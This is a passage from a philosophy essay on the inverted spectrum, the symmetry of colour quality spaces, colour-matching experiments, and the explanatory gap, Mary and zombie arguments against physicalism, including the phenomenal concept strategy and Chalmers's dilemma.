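3. If functionalism is true, creatures with the same functional organisation must have the same mental states.
4. So functionalism is false.

Functionalists can hardly deny the third premise. Ross explains in *Spectrum Inversion* that the two people's experiences have the same relations to stimuli, other mental states and behaviour, which are the relations functionalists use to characterise colour experience. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether such a pair of people is possible.

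Swapped colours are less of a problem for an identity theorist. If the state that grass causes in Nonvert is the one that tomatoes cause in Invert, then different brain states fill the same role in the two people, and the difference in experience could be a difference between those states. Lewis's treatment of the madman gives the same result. When Invert looks at a tomato, he is in the state that usually plays the green role in human beings, and so has the experience of green. The case would refute physicalism as a whole only if Invert and Nonvert were physical duplicates.

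"The experience of red" is an awkward phrase here, since Invert's experience is of a red thing but has the quality that Nonvert associates with grass. The philosopher Joseph Levine calls the felt quality "reddish" to separate it from the colour, and thinks the link between the two may be contingent. Byrne, in *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities*, questions whether people are aware of any such quality in addition to the colour of what they are looking at. Anyone who shares this doubt will find it hard to say how Invert's and Nonvert's experiences are supposed to differ.

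### From one morning to a whole lifetime

Sydney Shoemaker defended the possibility of inversion by starting with a case Wittgenstein described, in which the change happens to one person and is easy to detect.

1. Someone could wake up one day and find that red things look blue and blue things look red.
2. This person could learn to call glowing coals "red" again, while remembering that coals used to look different.
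3. The person could then forget how things used to look, and would behave just like someone who had lost those memories without any inversion.
4. If a person could get into this condition, another person could be in it from birth.

Dennett disputes the middle of this series. A person at the third stage has no sense that anything is wrong, so perhaps nothing is wrong. Perhaps learning to use the words normally again has restored the original experiences, or the memory of different-looking coals at the second stage was false. Other philosophers reject the fourth step because they think comparing how things look makes sense within one person's life but not between two people.

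Even if every step of the argument is sound, it shows only that an inverted person could behave normally. Functionalists can accept this, since two people who behave alike may be organised differently inside. Block and Fodor needed people who also match inside, and argued that the story of such people is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a coherent story may still be impossible. If Kripke is right, the story of heat without moving molecules is an example. If coherence were enough, the simpler story of a zombie would refute functionalism on its own.

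Smaller differences do exist. When researchers in 1968 asked 50 people to find the green that was neither bluish nor yellowish, their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, so a light that looks pure green to one person looks bluish to another. But these people gave different answers, so they are not examples of different experiences with the same role.

### Six hues on a circle

According to PhilPapers' *The Inverted Spectrum*, the argument assumes that colour experience has at least one axis of symmetry, which is widely but not universally accepted. This symmetry would be a feature of what Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, calls a quality space, which places similar qualities close together. Orange lies between red and yellow in this space because of how it looks, not because of its wavelengths.

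We can work out exactly what symmetry would allow in a small example. Place six hues evenly around a circle in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta, and let d(a, b) be the smallest number of steps from hue a to hue b. Red is one step from yellow and magenta, two from green and blue, and three from cyan. A rearrangement σ preserves every similarity if

d(σ(a), σ(b)) = d(a, b) for every pair of hues a and b.

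Six hues have 720 possible rearrangements, and 12 of them meet this condition. Red can move to any of the six places. Yellow must then take one of the two places next to red, which leaves only one place for each of the other hues. That gives 6 × 2 = 12 rearrangements, of which six are rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and six are reflections. If Invert's experiences differed from Nonvert's by any of these, the two would still agree about which of two hues was more like a third.

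Now add the fact that yellow is the lightest of the six. Any rearrangement that moves yellow would put some other hue in the lightest position, and Invert would notice. Only two rearrangements keep yellow in place. One moves nothing, and the other is a reflection across the line from yellow to blue:

| Nonvert's experience | red | yellow | green | cyan | blue | magenta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
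| Invert's experience | green | yellow | red | magenta | blue | cyan |

The swap of red and green that philosophers discuss keeps every role the same until we include a difference between the two hues. For example, green at full strength looks lighter than red at full strength on an ordinary computer screen. Once we include that fact, only the original arrangement keeps every role the same.

Adding more hues to the circle would not have helped. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove that no number of similarity comparisons can distinguish between arrangements connected by a symmetry of this kind. Seventy-two evenly spaced hues would have 144 such arrangements. Colours that also vary in lightness and vividness can break the symmetry, as the lightness of yellow did here.

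### Whether real colours are lopsided

Human colour experience has several asymmetries. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid reds and blues. If Locke's exchange of blue and yellow turned the whole hue circle halfway round, Invert would judge the strongest "blues" to be lighter than the strongest "yellows", and other people would notice. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. A half turn would map several bluish reds onto one yellowish green, so Invert could not tell apart some things that Nonvert can.

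Palmer suggested three exchanges that avoid the problem with light yellows. The first exchanges red with green, as in the table. The second exchanges blue with yellow and black with white, so that light yellows change places with dark blues. The third does both. These exchanges have difficulties too, because a dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour altogether, while a dark blue is still blue. Red also seems warm, although that may come from experience of fire.

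The shape of the colour chart is partly a matter of choice. The Natural Color System spaces four hues equally around its circle, and the Munsell system spaces five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* warns against assuming that exactly one of the many colour spaces is the real one, so a symmetrical chart is not good evidence that colour experience is symmetrical.

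Shoemaker and Block both thought that these details about human beings mattered little. Functionalism is a theory about every possible creature, so one possible creature with a symmetrical quality space would be enough to refute it, and experiments on people can't settle whether such a creature is possible. Shoemaker suggested somebody who sees only in black, white and grey, for whom light and dark could be swapped. Block suggested people much like us whose colour experience lacks our asymmetries. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that every possible quality space is asymmetrical. If they are right, no creature's qualities could be swapped without anyone being able to tell.

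### Matching colours without their names

Experiments can show how symmetrical people's judgements of colour are. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people to judge online how different the two colours in each pair looked. Most of the colour-blind participants probably had red-green colour blindness. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, and nobody judged more than 162 of them, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. From each pool they made a map in which colours judged similar lay close together.

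They then hid the names of the colours and had a program match the points on one map with those on another. The program used only the distances within each map and looked for the matching that best preserved them. It could have matched red with green if that had fitted better. Afterwards the researchers restored the names and counted how many colours the program had matched with themselves. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison.

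| Groups compared | Best match was the same colour | Same colour was among the five best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The typical and colour-blind groups made broadly similar judgements, with a correlation of 0.66 in the example that Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail. But reds and greens lay close together on the colour-blind map and far apart on the typical one, which was probably enough to prevent a match.

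If typical judgements were as symmetrical as the bare six-hue circle, the program would have been no more likely to find the correct matching than a rotated or reflected one. Its success is therefore good evidence that the judgements are asymmetrical, although a lopsided choice of colours could have produced some of the asymmetry. Xu and Kanan examined a separate set of judgements about nine vivid hues, spaced evenly around a standard computer colour wheel. With enough attempts, their program matched the hues correctly every time. On artificial data from a perfectly symmetrical ring, 64 times as many attempts made almost no difference, and every answer was an exact rotation or reflection. Even spacing on the colour wheel isn't quite even spacing to the eye, but this is still a better test than the 93 colours, because the positions on the wheel don't themselves favour the correct matching.

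We learn much less from the experiment about whether red looks the same to everyone. The University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) reports that, according to the senior researcher, Masafumi Oizumi, the team could not say anything about individual differences because it matched only groups. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person. Even those judgements would not distinguish Invert from Nonvert, since by hypothesis both make the same ones.

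The researchers accordingly treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They point out that large language models also produce colour similarities that match those of people with typical vision, and they don't conclude that the models see colours. In the companion study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, GPT-4 matched colour-blind people on only about 1% of colours. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, Allen objects to press coverage that called the work the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of colour. Allen argues that if red looked different to you, every other colour might too, and the relations between them could stay the same.

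### Swapping the codes in a program

Writing on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik looks for an inverted spectrum in his colour program by trying to swap green and blue. The program codes green light as 01 and blue light as 10. The table shows what the program prints for green light of 530 nanometres and blue light of 470 nanometres.

| What Tomasik exchanges | Output at 530 nm | Output at 470 nm |
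|---|---|---|
| Nothing | green, grass | blue, ocean |
| The codes | green, grass | blue, ocean |
| The codes and the words | blue, grass | green, ocean |
| The codes, the words and the associations | blue, ocean | green, grass |

Swapping only the codes changes nothing that the program prints. Tomasik finds it implausible that this would matter, since the codes were arbitrary. Swapping the words as well makes the program inconsistent, because it labels the colour of the ocean "green". Swapping the associations too restores the usual pairs of words and associations but attaches them to the wrong light, so that light from grass triggers the program's associations with the ocean. Tomasik concludes that every swap either makes a trivial change of symbols or creates an inconsistency.

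Someone who believes in inverted spectra will say that exchanging the codes is exactly what they meant. Invert was supposed to differ from Nonvert only in the quality of an experience, not in what the experience does. Calling the change trivial because the program still does the same things assumes that an experience is nothing more than what it does, which is the point at issue. Tomasik partly anticipates this reply, but thinks it would be silly to always call the code 10 the "blue experience", whatever light produced it.

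The idea that felt qualities could be swapped while roles stayed the same is probably silly for a two-digit code, since nobody has any reason beyond the code's role to think that 10 has a felt quality. The question is harder for people, because they believe they know from their own case that red has one. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument gives a functionalist a better reason than the program does to doubt that such swaps happen, because it doesn't begin by defining experience as a role. The program's codes are also easy to swap, because they record no similarities that an exchange could disturb.

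### Newman's objection

Asymmetries limit which colours could swap places within one quality space. They do not rule out someone having six qualities that no one else has ever experienced, related to one another exactly as our six hues are, including one that is the lightest. A description of these relations would fit both sets of qualities equally well.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this problem against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that science reveals the structure of the physical world but little about what has that structure. Newman objected that a claim about pure structure has almost no content, because any collection of things has every structure that its number of members allows.

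We could write the name of one hue inside each of six books, and call two books "neighbours" if their hues are neighbours on the colour circle. This relation between the books has exactly the same structure as the relation between the six hues. We can reproduce an asymmetry by labelling the "yellow" book as "special". So if we are told only that some relation arranges six things in a ring, all we learn is that there are at least six things. Putnam used the same freedom to define relations when he paired the states of an ordinary object with the states of any program he liked.

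Lewis's definition of "the experience of red" avoids this fault because it replaces only the mental words with variables and keeps words such as "tomato" and "causes". Seeing a ripe tomato does not typically cause a book, and no book makes English speakers say "red" when asked about a tomato. Tying the role to stimuli and behaviour therefore answers Newman's objection, because it excludes almost everything except certain states of people's brains. This would hold even if colour experience were perfectly symmetrical, since tomatoes would still mark one place on the colour circle.

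The answer does not exclude Invert, however. Tomatoes cause some state in Invert too, and that state leads to the word "red".

Block also devised a case against defining experiences by roles that extend to objects in the outside world. On his Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour. The sky is yellow, fire hydrants are green, and the inhabitants use "red" to mean green. Someone from Earth who arrives wearing lenses that reverse colours notices no difference. Block argues that after fifty years this person's word "red" would also mean green. The experience produced by a fire hydrant would then have the role of an experience of green, because green things would cause it and it would guide thoughts about green things, but it would still feel as it did on Earth, where the hydrants were red.

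Functionalists can reply by defining the roles from the retina inwards. The lenses reverse the colours before light reaches the retina, so everything from there inwards works as it did on Earth, and the theory correctly predicts that the hydrants will look the same. Newman's objection still fails, because "retina" and "speech" remain ordinary words, not variables. But this reply doesn't help with Invert and Nonvert, whose retinas, speech and internal organisation match.

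## Whether a full physical description leaves experience out

An identity theorist who traces the difference between Invert and Nonvert to their brains assumes that a full description of both brains, fillers included, would settle how a tomato looks to each of them. Three well-known arguments challenge that assumption: one about explanation, one about a colour scientist called Mary, and one about zombies. If any of them succeeds, even a perfect description of a brain state and its role leaves out the experience.

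### The form the arguments share

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, puts all three in the same form. Let P be the complete microphysical truth about the universe, which describes every fundamental physical thing at every place and time. P therefore covers every neuron and everything it does. Let Q be a truth about experience, such as the truth that somebody is conscious, or that seeing red has a particular feel for most people.

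1. There is an epistemic gap between P and Q. Someone who knew P and reasoned perfectly still could not work out Q.
2. If there is an epistemic gap, there is also an ontological gap, which means that Q is a further fact about the world.
3. If Q is a further fact, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Physicalists have to reject one of the first two premises. Chalmers calls those who deny the epistemic gap type-A materialists. Dennett is the best-known example, and Lewis's definition of pain by its role commits him to the same view. Type-B materialists, such as Papineau and Block, accept the epistemic gap but reject the second premise.

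### Levine's explanatory gap

Kripke had argued that C-fibre activity without pain seems possible, and that identity theorists can't explain this appearance away. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, took the same intuition seriously but drew a weaker conclusion from it. He compared "Pain is the firing of C-fibres" with "Heat is the motion of molecules". People knew heat as whatever makes them feel warm, makes mercury expand and makes some gases rise. Chemistry and physics show how moving molecules can do these things, and then there is nothing more to understand about heat. Pain seems different:

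1. A physical account fully explains pain only if it makes everything in our concept of pain intelligible.
2. Our concept of pain includes how pain feels as well as what it does.
3. The firing of C-fibres explains what pain does, such as how a pinprick leads somebody to pull away.
4. Nothing about the firing of C-fibres makes it fit the feeling of pain any better than it would fit some other feeling.
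5. So "Pain is the firing of C-fibres" leaves the feeling of pain unexplained.

Levine made the same point about colour. The physical account of what happens when people look at cucumbers would fit just as well if they had the experience we have when we look at ripe apples. He thought that describing a functional role instead of neurons doesn't help, since we can still ask why that role comes with one experience rather than the other.

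In later work, Levine held that a good explanation must let us deduce what it explains, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If we know that lightning is an electrical discharge and that atmospheric conditions were right for a large discharge at a certain time, we can deduce that lightning occurred. Such a deduction can fail because our description of the mechanism is incomplete, because chance is involved, or because some unknown factor is at work. Levine thinks that we still can't deduce consciousness, however much detail we add about the brain.

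Some facts may have no explanation. Nobody has derived the strength of gravity from anything more basic, but physicists do not see this as a reason to doubt their theories. Levine considered the reply that consciousness is also a brute fact, but thought it a poor candidate because it occurs only in highly organised systems such as brains, and a materialist should expect every phenomenon at that level to have a mechanism that explains it.

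Levine did not conclude that materialism is false, because something can be physical even if nobody can see how. That conclusion requires the further premise that whatever physical facts leave unexplained is not physical. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* lists Jackson and Chalmers among those who infer dualism from the gap, and Levine among those who do not. But according to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he increasingly questions in his later work whether physicalism can provide the missing explanation.

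The gap also makes it hard to find out which identity is true. Suppose aliens like Lewis's Martian have valves that open in situations where our C-fibres would fire. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, or it might be the broader state of either C-fibres firing or valves opening. Levine could not think of any evidence that would show which hypothesis is true, a difficulty close to Block's harder problem.

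### Mary

Jackson published the story of Mary in 1982. Mary is a scientist with unlimited powers of reasoning who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. As Howell and Alter tell it, she learns all of a completed physics, chemistry and neuroscience from lectures on a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what each brain state causes and what causes it.
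2. When she first sees red, she learns something, namely what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact that she did not know before.
4. So there is a fact about colour vision that is not a physical fact.
5. If physicalism is true, there are no such facts.
6. So physicalism is false.

The third step is easy to overlook because "learning something" usually means learning a fact. Most physicalists who accept the second step have argued against the third.

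### Zombies

The third argument replaces the scientist with a whole imaginary world, physically identical to ours, in which nobody is conscious. Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, states it as follows:

1. P & ~Q is conceivable. That is, we can conceive of a world where every physical truth about our world holds but some truth about experience does not.
2. If P & ~Q is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
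3. If P & ~Q is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Conceivable" has two technical senses here. In the weaker sense, a situation is conceivable if reasoning alone could not rule it out. The stronger sense, which Chalmers thinks is more important, requires that somebody can form a clear and distinct idea of it. The first premise does not imply, in either sense, that zombies exist or that they could exist under the actual laws of nature, and Chalmers thinks that they could not.

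The third premise follows from what physicalists believe. If the physical facts fix everything, then for every positive truth T,

□(P → T),

where the box means "necessarily". Balog adds the word "positive" because a truth such as "There are no angels" would be false in a world with all our physics and some angels as well. "Somebody is conscious" is a positive truth, so if a zombie world is possible, P does not guarantee it. The argument also works with an inverted world, physically identical to ours, in place of a zombie world.

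The two groups of physicalists reply at different points:

| Argument | Physicalists who deny the gap | Physicalists who accept the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Levine's gap | The role of pain includes everything about its feeling, so nothing remains to explain | Something remains unexplained because of our concepts |
| Mary | She learns no new fact | She learns to think of an old fact in a new way |
| Zombies | They are not really conceivable | They are conceivable but impossible |

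### Denying that anything is left over

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that there is no gap by comparing consciousness with life. Biologists may disagree about borderline cases, but nobody can conceive of a creature that has all the biological properties of life but isn't alive. If "conscious" is likewise a word for a collection of functions, a zombie, which has all of them, is conscious. He makes a similar point about cars. A child thinks of a car as a noisy thing with seat belts that takes people places. Someone who knew how atoms behave could simulate many arrangements of atoms, find that some fit this idea, and deduce that they were cars.

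The deduction works for cars because the child's idea consists of what cars do and what parts they have. Critics deny that the idea of pain is like this. Tomasik replies that "consciousness" may have begun as a vague word for whatever happens when he has experiences, just as people talked about rocks long before they knew what rocks are made of. Scientists then discovered that what happens is brain processes.

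This reply resembles Smart's topic-neutral paraphrase and has the same weakness. Tomasik's definition counts a creature as conscious only if what goes on in it resembles what goes on in him. A zombie's brain resembles his in every physical respect, but that is enough only if no other respects matter, which is what the two sides disagree about. So the definition is compatible with physicalism but doesn't show that zombies are inconceivable.

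Dennett applies the same view to Mary. He thinks most people imagine her as someone who merely knows a lot. In his version of the story, her captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. She notices at once, because she knows exactly how her brain would respond to blue and to yellow. The story gives us good reason not to trust quick intuitions about a case that involves impossible amounts of knowledge. But Mary could detect the trick by comparing her reaction to the banana with what she had read, so it does not follow that she knew what seeing blue would be like before she saw it.

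Balog and Chalmers both point out that anyone who denies the gap also has to explain why so many people think there is one. This requires explaining why people report qualia at all.

### Learning without learning a fact

Lewis agreed that Mary gains something but denied that it is a fact. He developed Laurence Nemirow's suggestion that knowing what it is like to see red is a set of abilities, chiefly to remember, imagine, and recognise the experience. Someone who has read every book about swimming may still be unable to swim, and nobody concludes from this that there are nonphysical facts about swimming. Lewis therefore accepted the second step of Jackson's argument but rejected the third.

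Mary does gain these abilities, but there are two reasons to doubt that they are all she gains. First, someone looking at a particular shade of red knows what it looks like, yet most people could not pick out that exact shade an hour later or imagine it as distinct from similar shades. They seem to have the knowledge without the abilities. Second, Mary can reason from what she has learned. She might think, "If seeing red is like this, my sister has been having experiences like this for years." What she has learned apparently serves as a premise in that argument, which an ability can't do.

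Others say that Mary gains a new state of her own brain. A 2011 thought experiment about an imaginary creature called Martha describes how this could happen. Martha's mind is a network of many simple parts, and only a small portion of it connects to speech. That portion contains a good model of the whole network, so Martha can predict what will happen in her when she first sees colours. But predicting this doesn't form the connections that seeing colours would form, just as studying a muscle doesn't strengthen it. When Martha sees colours, a vast number of connections change in parts that she can't put into words. After any large change, one part of her mind searches the portion connected to speech for the new idea that caused it. This time it finds none, and she feels that she has learned something but can't say what.

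Martha is a purely physical system that knows the relevant physical facts about herself and still reports learning something. So if Mary made the same report, it would not by itself be evidence of nonphysical facts. However, the story describes only the connections in Martha's network and her reports. It doesn't establish whether red looks like anything to her, which people who think Mary discovers what red looks like will want to know.

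On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik combines this idea with the philosopher Earl Conee's suggestion that Mary gains acquaintance with an experience. A man may know a good deal about his friend's late mother without ever having met her. Similarly, Mary knew about the experience of red but had never had it. Tomasik thinks consciousness seems inexplicable because explaining it involves moving from looking at a system to being that system, which no other scientific explanation requires. He worries that this may be "just linguistic trickery", and there is some reason for that worry. A stone is itself without being acquainted with anything. Also, people who finally meet somebody usually learn facts about them, such as what their voice sounds like.

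Jackson later rejected his own argument. In 1982 he had accepted that qualia have no physical effects. But if they have none, the look of red plays no part in making Mary say that she has learned something, and it is hard to see how what she says could be evidence about it. By 2003 he was defending physicalism. He argued that an experience of red represents things in the world as being a certain way, and that it is an illusion to think the experience has a further quality of its own. On this view, when Mary sees red she comes to represent the world in a new way and gains the abilities Lewis described. Many philosophers still accept Jackson's original argument, and his change of mind doesn't show where it fails, but it does show how serious a problem he thought dualists face if physical events have only physical causes.

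### Whether identities need an explanation

Physicalists who accept the gap sometimes reply that nobody should have expected an explanation. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman orator. A historian can explain how he came to have both names and how we know they belong to one man, but not why Cicero is Tully, because that would mean explaining why a man is himself. Likewise, if the experience of red is the firing pattern N1, we can't sensibly ask why N1 is the experience of red.

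Block partly accepts this reply, agreeing that no genuine identity has an explanation. But he says that the claim that water is H2O doesn't puzzle us at all, while the claim that an experience is a rhythm of brain activity is at least as puzzling as the claim that it has such a rhythm as its basis. He thinks we can still explain how an identity could be true, meaning how two such different concepts could pick out the same thing. He compares our position with that of people before Einstein, who had no way of understanding how the concepts of mass and energy could pick out the same thing.

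Levine had suggested that the puzzling identities are those in which one side gives us a substantive idea of the thing, as the feeling of pain does. Block offers the counterexample "Orange is yellowish red". Someone can think of orange by picturing it, and of yellowish red only in words, without being puzzled that they are the same colour.

Chalmers and Jackson, in a joint paper of 2001, went further and denied that ordinary scientific identities are beyond explanation. In their view, someone who knew all the lower-level facts about the world could deduce that water is H2O. In simplified form, the deduction is like Lewis's argument about pain:

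1. Water is the clear, drinkable liquid in our rivers and lakes. (This comes from the concept of water.)
2. H2O is the clear, drinkable liquid in our rivers and lakes. (This follows from the facts about molecules, where they are and how they behave.)
3. So water is H2O.

The identity of Cicero and Tully also follows from other facts, even though nobody asks why Cicero is Tully. Balog reports Chalmers's view that the concept of Cicero involves a description such as "the Roman orator at the beginning of the chain of uses that led to this one". Someone who knew enough history could trace the uses of "Cicero" and "Tully" back to one man. Chalmers and the physicalists who accept the gap agree that no description of the role of the experience of red captures how red looks. If they are right, there is no such deduction for that experience.

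Block and Robert Stalnaker had argued in 1999 that even the deduction about water fails. They described "ghost water", nonphysical stuff that exists alongside H2O and has all the same effects. If reasoning alone can't exclude ghost water, it can't show that H2O is the only thing that fits our idea of water. Scientists would have to reject ghost water because it is superfluous, not inconceivable. Identity theorists could then reject nonphysical pain for the same reason, as Smart did.

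Balog grants that ghost water may be conceivable but thinks the two cases differ. If ghost water existed, "water" would apply to both it and H2O, so it still wouldn't make sense to say that water merely accompanies H2O. But it does make sense to say that pain merely accompanies a brain state, and some dualists believe this. Levine marks the difference with a notion of "thick" conceivability, which applies to zombies but, as Chalmers reports, not to H2O that isn't water. So pain is a special case even if Chalmers and Jackson are wrong about what we can deduce.

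Tomasik, on Reducing Suffering, approvingly quotes another objection from Chalmers. When scientists find a connection they can't explain in more basic terms, they normally call it a fundamental law, and a law connects two different things. A physicalist who calls such a connection an identity seems to do so mainly to save physicalism. This is a little unfair, because identity theorists also have Smart's argument from simplicity, and their theory allows experiences to cause behaviour. But the reply about Cicero gives neither reason. It shows that a true identity leaves no further question about why it holds, which doesn't help someone who doubts the identity. Tomasik later added that his criticism was not meant for physicalists who explain why the gap arises.

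### Two concepts of one state

These physicalists base their explanation on phenomenal concepts, which are concepts of experiences that a person has by having, remembering or imagining those experiences. Daniel Stoljar named this approach the phenomenal concept strategy. Mabaquiao writes in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and a Master Argument* that it is widely regarded as the most promising physicalist defence.

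On Papineau's account, Mary can think about the experience of red in scientific terms while she is in her room, but she has no phenomenal concept of it. After she sees a red rose, she can think, "Seeing red is THAT experience". The thought is new to her, but it is about a state she already knew about, so it is true because of a fact she already knew. Similarly, someone who knows that Cicero was an orator may be surprised to hear that Tully was, even though Cicero and Tully are the same man.

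Papineau thinks Mary needs to see red because her visual system has to store a pattern, which he calls a sensory template, before she can think about the experience in this way. People could have been born with templates for every colour. Mary could then have imagined red while still in her room, and the thought experiment would not have worked. Mary's lack therefore looks more like an accident of human biology than a limit on what physics can describe.

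Phenomenal concepts may also explain why zombies are conceivable. If the concept of pain is not a concept of a role, no description of roles or neurons will contradict the thought that the pain is missing. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, point out that people can have any amount of physical information and still think that all of it might be true while this feeling was absent. They could think this even if the feeling were a brain state, so the second premise of the zombie argument does not follow from the first.

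Papineau, himself a physicalist, also explains why physicalism seems false even to people who accept it. To think about pain with a phenomenal concept, a person has to be in pain or imagine it, so the thought itself is a little like being in pain, whereas thinking about neurons is not. The scientific description "leaves out" pain in the sense that using it produces no pain, but it can still refer to pain, just as people can think about measles without catching it. Papineau calls it the antipathetic fallacy to conclude that the description fails to refer to pain because using it produces none. He thinks this fallacy also explains why zombies seem possible. Someone who believes that Cicero and Tully were two men will naturally believe that one could have existed without the other. Similarly, because pain already seems distinct from brain activity, it seems that the brain activity could occur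 without the pain.

Philosophers disagree about how phenomenal concepts work. Loar compared them with the concept of a kind of cactus held by someone who can recognise it as "one of those" but knows nothing about cacti. Others compare them with "I" and "now". A person could know the time of every event in history and still not know what time it is now, and nobody thinks that "now" names a nonphysical property of the universe. Chalmers objects that this second comparison doesn't fit Mary. If Mary doesn't know what time it is, her ignorance depends on her position in time, and an outside observer who knows all the objective facts about her is not missing anything. But anyone who has never seen red, whoever and wherever they are, can know all the physical facts and still not know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato.

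Balog prefers the view that a phenomenal concept contains an example of the experience, as a quotation contains the word it is about. When a person in pain thinks "this feeling", the pain is part of the thought and makes it a thought about pain. The person directly grasps what the pain is like because they are in pain while thinking about it, and that grasp doesn't depend on information about causes or neurons. A neural description of the same state therefore can't explain to them why it feels this way.

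### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no account of this kind can succeed. Let C be the claim that human beings have concepts with the special feature, such as containing an example of the experience. C must explain our epistemic situation, meaning which of our beliefs about experience are true, how well justified they are, and whether they give us substantial knowledge. C must also have a physical explanation itself, since otherwise the account only replaces a mystery about experiences with one about concepts. He argues that C can't meet both requirements.

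1. Either we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a human being for whom C is false, or we can't.
2. If we can, there is an explanatory gap between the physical facts and C, so C has no physical explanation.
3. If we can't, then C is true of zombies, because they are physical duplicates of human beings.
4. Zombies do not share our epistemic situation.
5. So if C is true of zombies, C does not explain our epistemic situation.
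6. So either C has no physical explanation, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

The argument does not assume that zombies are possible. It needs only the assumption that they are conceivable, which the physicalists in question accept.

Chalmers supports the fourth premise by imagining a zombie duplicate of Mary leaving her own black-and-white room. The duplicate gains the ability to sort red things from others, and perhaps the knowledge that she is in "this state now". But she has no conscious experience, so unlike Mary, she does not learn what it is like to see red.

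He also considers the concepts from an engineer's point of view. Suppose we build a system that can embed one of its internal states, N, in a thought of the form "That state: N". We would expect the system to know that it is in that state. If we replaced N with a different state M that had the same causes and effects, we would not expect the system to know anything different. So if we start from purely physical materials, the embedding does not seem to give the system any knowledge of what N is like in itself. We would expect such knowledge if we assumed from the start that N was an experience, but that would assume what we wanted to explain.

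### Answers to the dilemma

Some physicalists deny that zombies are worse off than we are. When a zombie says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" might refer to one of its brain states, which would make the statement true. Chalmers calls the states that zombies would know about in this way "schmenomenal". He interprets Papineau as leaning towards such a view, at least about a silicon zombie.

Against this, Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing. One says they are conscious only in the sense of performing certain functions, and the other insists they are conscious in some further sense. The first zombie seems clearly right, although in our world the second speaker would be. Chalmers adds that when we conceive of zombies, we conceive of beings with no inner life to know about, rather than beings with a different but equally rich one. This fits what most people mean by "zombie", but a physicalist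 can ask whether people's judgement about the two zombies is reliable, since the physical and causal facts about the zombies' beliefs are the same as those about ours.

Murillo-Lara objects that Chalmers gives the wrong reason for the difference between zombies and us. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If a creature needs all our psychological attributes to share our epistemic situation, lacking that state is enough to exclude zombies, so their exclusion does not count against C. The objection is fair, but it may not help much. If C explains what we know only when we add that we have experiences, we still have to explain the experiences.

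Balog gives the most careful answer. She accepts both halves of Chalmers's conclusion but denies that they threaten physicalism. She argues that the same fact about our concepts can be described in physical terms, for example as one neural state containing another, or in terms of experience, as a thought that contains a feeling. The physical facts explain this fact under its physical description. But the fact explains our epistemic situation only when it is described in terms of experience, because a person's grasp of pain depends on there being something it is like to be in pain. No explanation connects the two descriptions, but a physicalist would expect this, since only one of them uses phenomenal concepts.

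Chalmers anticipated an answer like this and called it circular, because it uses phenomenal concepts to explain a gap that concerns phenomenal concepts. He also thought it gives physicalists no new support, because they need some other reason to believe that a gap in explanation can exist in a purely physical world, and with that reason they don't need the theory of concepts. Balog replies that Chalmers argues in a circle too, because he can reject her account only by assuming that a gap in explanation always reveals a gap in reality. Her account is meant to show why that assumption could be false. Each side can defend itself from its own main assumption, but neither can refute the other without relying on its own. Balog calls this a stalemate and thinks it is enough for physicalists to resist the three arguments.

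Balog's conclusion about the arguments against physicalism seems right, since none of them can get from what we can't deduce to what does not exist without assuming something that physicalists have reason to question. She thinks the choice has to depend on which view gives the simpler and more powerful account of the world as a whole. Physicalists can say that their view explains how pain moves a hand without adding a second cause, and Chalmers can say that his gives a better account of possibility and necessity. But a physicalist who uses Balog's defense can't claim that nothing about pain remains to be explained, because on her account pain is a physical state, yet no description of that state in terms of neurons and roles will show why it hurts.

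## Whether it is enough to explain why red seems indescribable

Some physicalists hope they only have to explain why so many people think physical descriptions leave experience out. They would find out what makes people believe that red has an inexplicable quality, show that ordinary brain activity is enough to produce that belief, and conclude that there is no such quality to explain.

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, named the first part of this project the meta-problem, which is the problem of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. The data are what he calls problem reports, such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". Making a report is behaviour, so by his classification the meta-problem is one of the easy problems. He wants a solution in topic-neutral terms, which for him, as for Smart, are terms that don't mention experience. Otherwise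 someone could answer that consciousness seems puzzling because people have noticed that it is puzzling, which would bring back the hard problem.

Nobody knows how common these intuitions are. Chalmers assumes they are widespread outside philosophy, but he found little research on them. One of the few relevant studies, by Gottlieb and Lombrozo in 2018, found that people think science will have more trouble explaining phenomena that involve subjective experience.

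### Sensations as symbols without visible parts

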